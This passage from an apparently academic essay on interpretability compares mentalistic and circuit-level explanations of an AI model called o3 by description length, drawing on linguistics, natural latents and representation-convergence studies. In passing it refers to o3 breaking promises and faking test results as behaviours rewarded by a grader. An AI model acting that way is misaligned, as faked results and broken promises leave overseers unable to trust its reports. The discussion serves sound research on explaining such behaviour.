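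In *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, Petersen uses conditional complexity to determine whether two explanations compete. He defines the information that a string a provides about a string b as K(b) − K(b|a), the number of bits that knowing a saves in describing b. An explanation is partial if it provides information about the program in the best possible compression of the data. Suppose the mentalistic account saves 300 bits in describing that program and the circuit-level account saves 500. If they save 800 bits together, they don't overlap, and a reader should want both. If they save only 500 together, the mentalistic account adds nothing to the circuit-level one. Petersen measures competition by dividing the overlap by the smaller saving. If the two accounts save 700 bits together, they overlap by 100 bits, so the measure is 100/300, or one third.

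Nobody has the best possible compression, so Petersen suggests checking whether each explanation helps to compress what the other leaves as noise. For o3, researchers could take the runs that the mentalistic account predicts wrongly, check whether the circuit-level account predicts them better than chance, and then do the reverse.

An obvious worry about this proposal is that the reader's background beliefs may be wrong. Someone who believes that every machine is obedient needs very few bits to describe o3 as obedient. There is also a philosophical challenge to the importance of brevity for us. Many philosophers say that laws of nature are valuable because they pack a lot of useful information into a form that agents like us can handle. *From Nomic Humeanism to Normative Relativism* argues that the principle behind this explanation conflicts with our best account of practical rationality.

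The best proposal is to state the reader's background along with the explanation's length. For example, an explanation might be described as "shorter for people who know English and have no feature dictionary." Others can check that claim, and it helps someone decide what to put in a report for the public. The shorter length is evidence about o3 only if the reader's background assumptions about systems like o3 are accurate.

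### Notation as a hypothesis

In *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle rated sets of pronunciation rules by how few symbols it takes to write them. The limited speech that children hear fits many possible grammars, and the rating was meant to pick out the one they actually learn. Chomsky and Halle therefore treated the choice of notation as an empirical hypothesis about which generalizations are real in human languages.

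In ordinary letters, a rule about p, t and k is as short as a rule about p, n and z. Languages often treat p, t and k as a group, but a rule for p, n and z alone would be very odd. English speakers, for example, add a puff of air to p, t and k at the start of a stressed syllable. Chomsky and Halle wrote each sound as a bundle of features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. A few features pick out p, t and k together, while p, n and z each need a separate description. This notation makes the common kind of rule short, and linguists would have reason to change it if rules like the one for p, n and z turned out to be common.

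For AI, the matching evidence would be which behaviors change together. The mentalistic account of o3 groups its broken promises with behaviors such as faking test results, because a grader that rewards only finished tasks would reward both. If new documents about what the grader rewards change how often o3 breaks promises but not how often it fakes results, the group is too broad. Researchers can test the circuit-level grouping by suppressing the 20 features and recording which behaviors change. The extra verses and the chocolate that Lindsey and colleagues studied changed together in a similar test, which somewhat supports grouping them under "It wants to please the reward model".

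Chomsky and Halle themselves raised a serious objection in their last chapter. Reversing every feature value in their description of English would leave the rules exactly as long, but they would describe a system unlike any human language. Planner-reward pairs have the same symmetry, since negating both halves changes the length very little. Chomsky and Halle responded by adding conventions that make the usual value of a feature shorter to write than the unusual one. Researchers could likewise give "wants approval and seeks it" a shorter code than "wants disapproval and always fails to get it".

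Linguists could base their conventions on a wide range of languages, but AI researchers have fewer systems to study, and many of those were trained on similar text. Researchers can still avoid circular reasoning by using some models to choose a notation and testing it on others. If the explanations that are short in that notation also predict the behavior of the other models well, their shortness is some evidence in their favor.

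### Concepts that learners share

A related proposal is to use the distinctions that many learners arrive at independently as the basic terms. If every capable model develops a feature for what its grader rewards, that feature could be a basic term, while a feature that only o3 has would need a definition.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one learner's concept is guaranteed to be available to another. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must account for everything that links the observations, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Alice's latent is natural if its value can also be worked out from either observation alone. For example, we can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either half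 of it, and once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one half from the detailed state of the other.

The main theorem is that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, each observation reveals it, so the observations have it in common, and Bob's latent must determine whatever they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent, so Alice has the guarantee only if each observation determines hers. Approximate versions of both results also hold.

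Suppose the two observations are o3's behavior in 300 promise tests and in 300 coding tests, and Alice's latent is which of the two sets of documents o3 read. If both sets are equally likely, we start with one bit of uncertainty. At rates of 87% and 9%, a single promise test leaves about half a bit of uncertainty on average, and 300 tests leave practically none. If the coding tests are equally revealing and nothing else links the two kinds of test, this latent is very nearly natural. Any circuit-level account that explains the link must then contain almost all the information about what o3 read about the behavior its grader rewards, even if the account has no term for it.

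The theorem connects the two vocabularies by showing that the circuit-level variables determine the mentalistic one, but it doesn't limit the length of the translation, which could be enormously long. It also gives no basis for choosing between a concept and a relabeled version of it, since each determines the other. Alice and Bob still have to agree beforehand on how to divide the world into observations, and Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

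In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *Beyond Language* (2026) finds similar geometric structure for reasoning in different families of language models, with a correlation-based score above 0.79 even between GPT-2 and Llama.

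Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, the test takes the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counts how many pairs appear on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of 13.5% on the original collection, but only 0.8% on a collection of 15 million pairs. In a collection that large, the pictures most similar to a photo of a car might show cars in the same pose, while the most similar captions might describe the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection, so the models do seem to share broad categories.

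In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how similar models look by chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then corrected for that similarity. After the correction, agreement about which items are near each other still rose with the language model's ability, but for a measure of overall geometry, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement on relations from agreement on distances.

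Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these results conflict less than they seem to. Two models that agree on which items are neighbors can still disagree on the distances, and so pass a weak test but fail a strong one. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in overlap on large collections at least partly to the ten nearest items being much closer in those collections. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it picks the best-matching layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

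A circuit-level vocabulary requires agreement on individual features, for which the evidence is weaker. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and only 30% of the features were shared. Agreement also depends heavily on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features had a match across starting points in a dictionary of 512 features, but only 54.5% did in one of 32,768 features.

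*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the useful information. The unstable ones often reflect a structure that recurs, but each dictionary divides it differently. A vocabulary of stable features would therefore be less arbitrary than a whole dictionary, but it would leave out some of what the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly finds better support for the claim that models share algorithms than for the claim that they share representations.

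Learners may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the resemblance comes from the models' shared design. After training, the models were more alike in how they processed inputs than in how they reached decisions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped related concepts, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms. This suggests that the models had learned which words occur together in their training text.

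Models that learn from human writing will all learn how people use mental terms such as "wants", so their agreement is not independent evidence that the word fits o3. One response is to compare models that have as little in common as possible, such as image and language models, but so far these agree mainly on broad categories. Two systems could also converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out. A term for that distinction would shorten some circuit-level accounts, but people would still need to learn what it means.

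### Rankings that hold across a list of vocabularies

Researchers can use several vocabularies instead of choosing one. They rank the two accounts in each vocabulary and trust the ranking only if it is the same in all of them.

1. Fix the behavioral data, the two accounts and the method of encoding errors.
2. List the vocabularies before calculating any lengths. Include the one that each side prefers, one with both sets of terms and one with neither.
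3. Write both accounts in each vocabulary, with equal effort to shorten them, and count the definition of every term that the vocabulary lacks. Always count the definition of a term that someone coined for this behavior.
4. Accept a ranking only if the same account is shorter in every vocabulary, by more than further searching or a small change of notation could plausibly reverse.

The results below are for the invented comparison, assuming that the definitions of mental terms always take 100,000 bits and those of circuit terms always take 30,000. Each entry names the account with the shorter total and shows how much shorter it is.

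| Basic terms | After 10,000 outputs | After 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Mentalistic, by 46,524 bits | Circuit-level, by 277,755 bits |
| Circuit | Circuit-level, by 83,476 bits | Circuit-level, by 407,755 bits |
| Both | Mentalistic, by 16,524 bits | Circuit-level, by 307,755 bits |
| Neither | Circuit-level, by 53,476 bits | Circuit-level, by 377,755 bits |

After 10,000 outputs, the ranking of the two accounts depends on the vocabulary, so the test is inconclusive. It first becomes conclusive at about 152,000 outputs, when the circuit-level account ranks above the other even in the vocabulary that treats mental terms as basic. After a million outputs, the circuit-level account ranks higher in all four vocabularies.

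If both accounts make the same number of errors, adding behaviors can produce a verdict, but adding outputs can't. Suppose each new behavior takes 200 bits to explain in mental terms and 20,000 in circuit terms, and the same definitions serve for every behavior. With circuit terms basic, five behaviors take 101,000 bits in the mentalistic account and 100,000 in the circuit-level one, while six take 101,200 bits and 120,000 bits respectively. From the sixth behavior on, the mentalistic account is shorter in all four vocabularies, though step 4 might require a few more behaviors before the lead is large enough. The circuits might also share parts, which would shorten the circuit-level account and delay the verdict.

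The biggest obstacle to applying the test to real systems is that nobody has a complete definition of "believes" in circuit terms. The test can still rule out the mentalistic account when it is longer than its rival even without the definition, since adding the definition would make it longer. If the account is shorter without the definition, the test is inconclusive until someone writes one.

Critics can object that choosing the list is another way of choosing a vocabulary. The list can't include every language, because for any ranking there is a rigged language that reverses it. But people who disagree about o3 can agree on a list more easily than on a single vocabulary, since each side can add the terms it prefers. Anyone who distrusts the result can add another vocabulary and repeat the calculation. If the data and the accounts stay fixed, an addition can cancel a verdict but never reverse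 it, because the losing account is still longer in every vocabulary already on the list.
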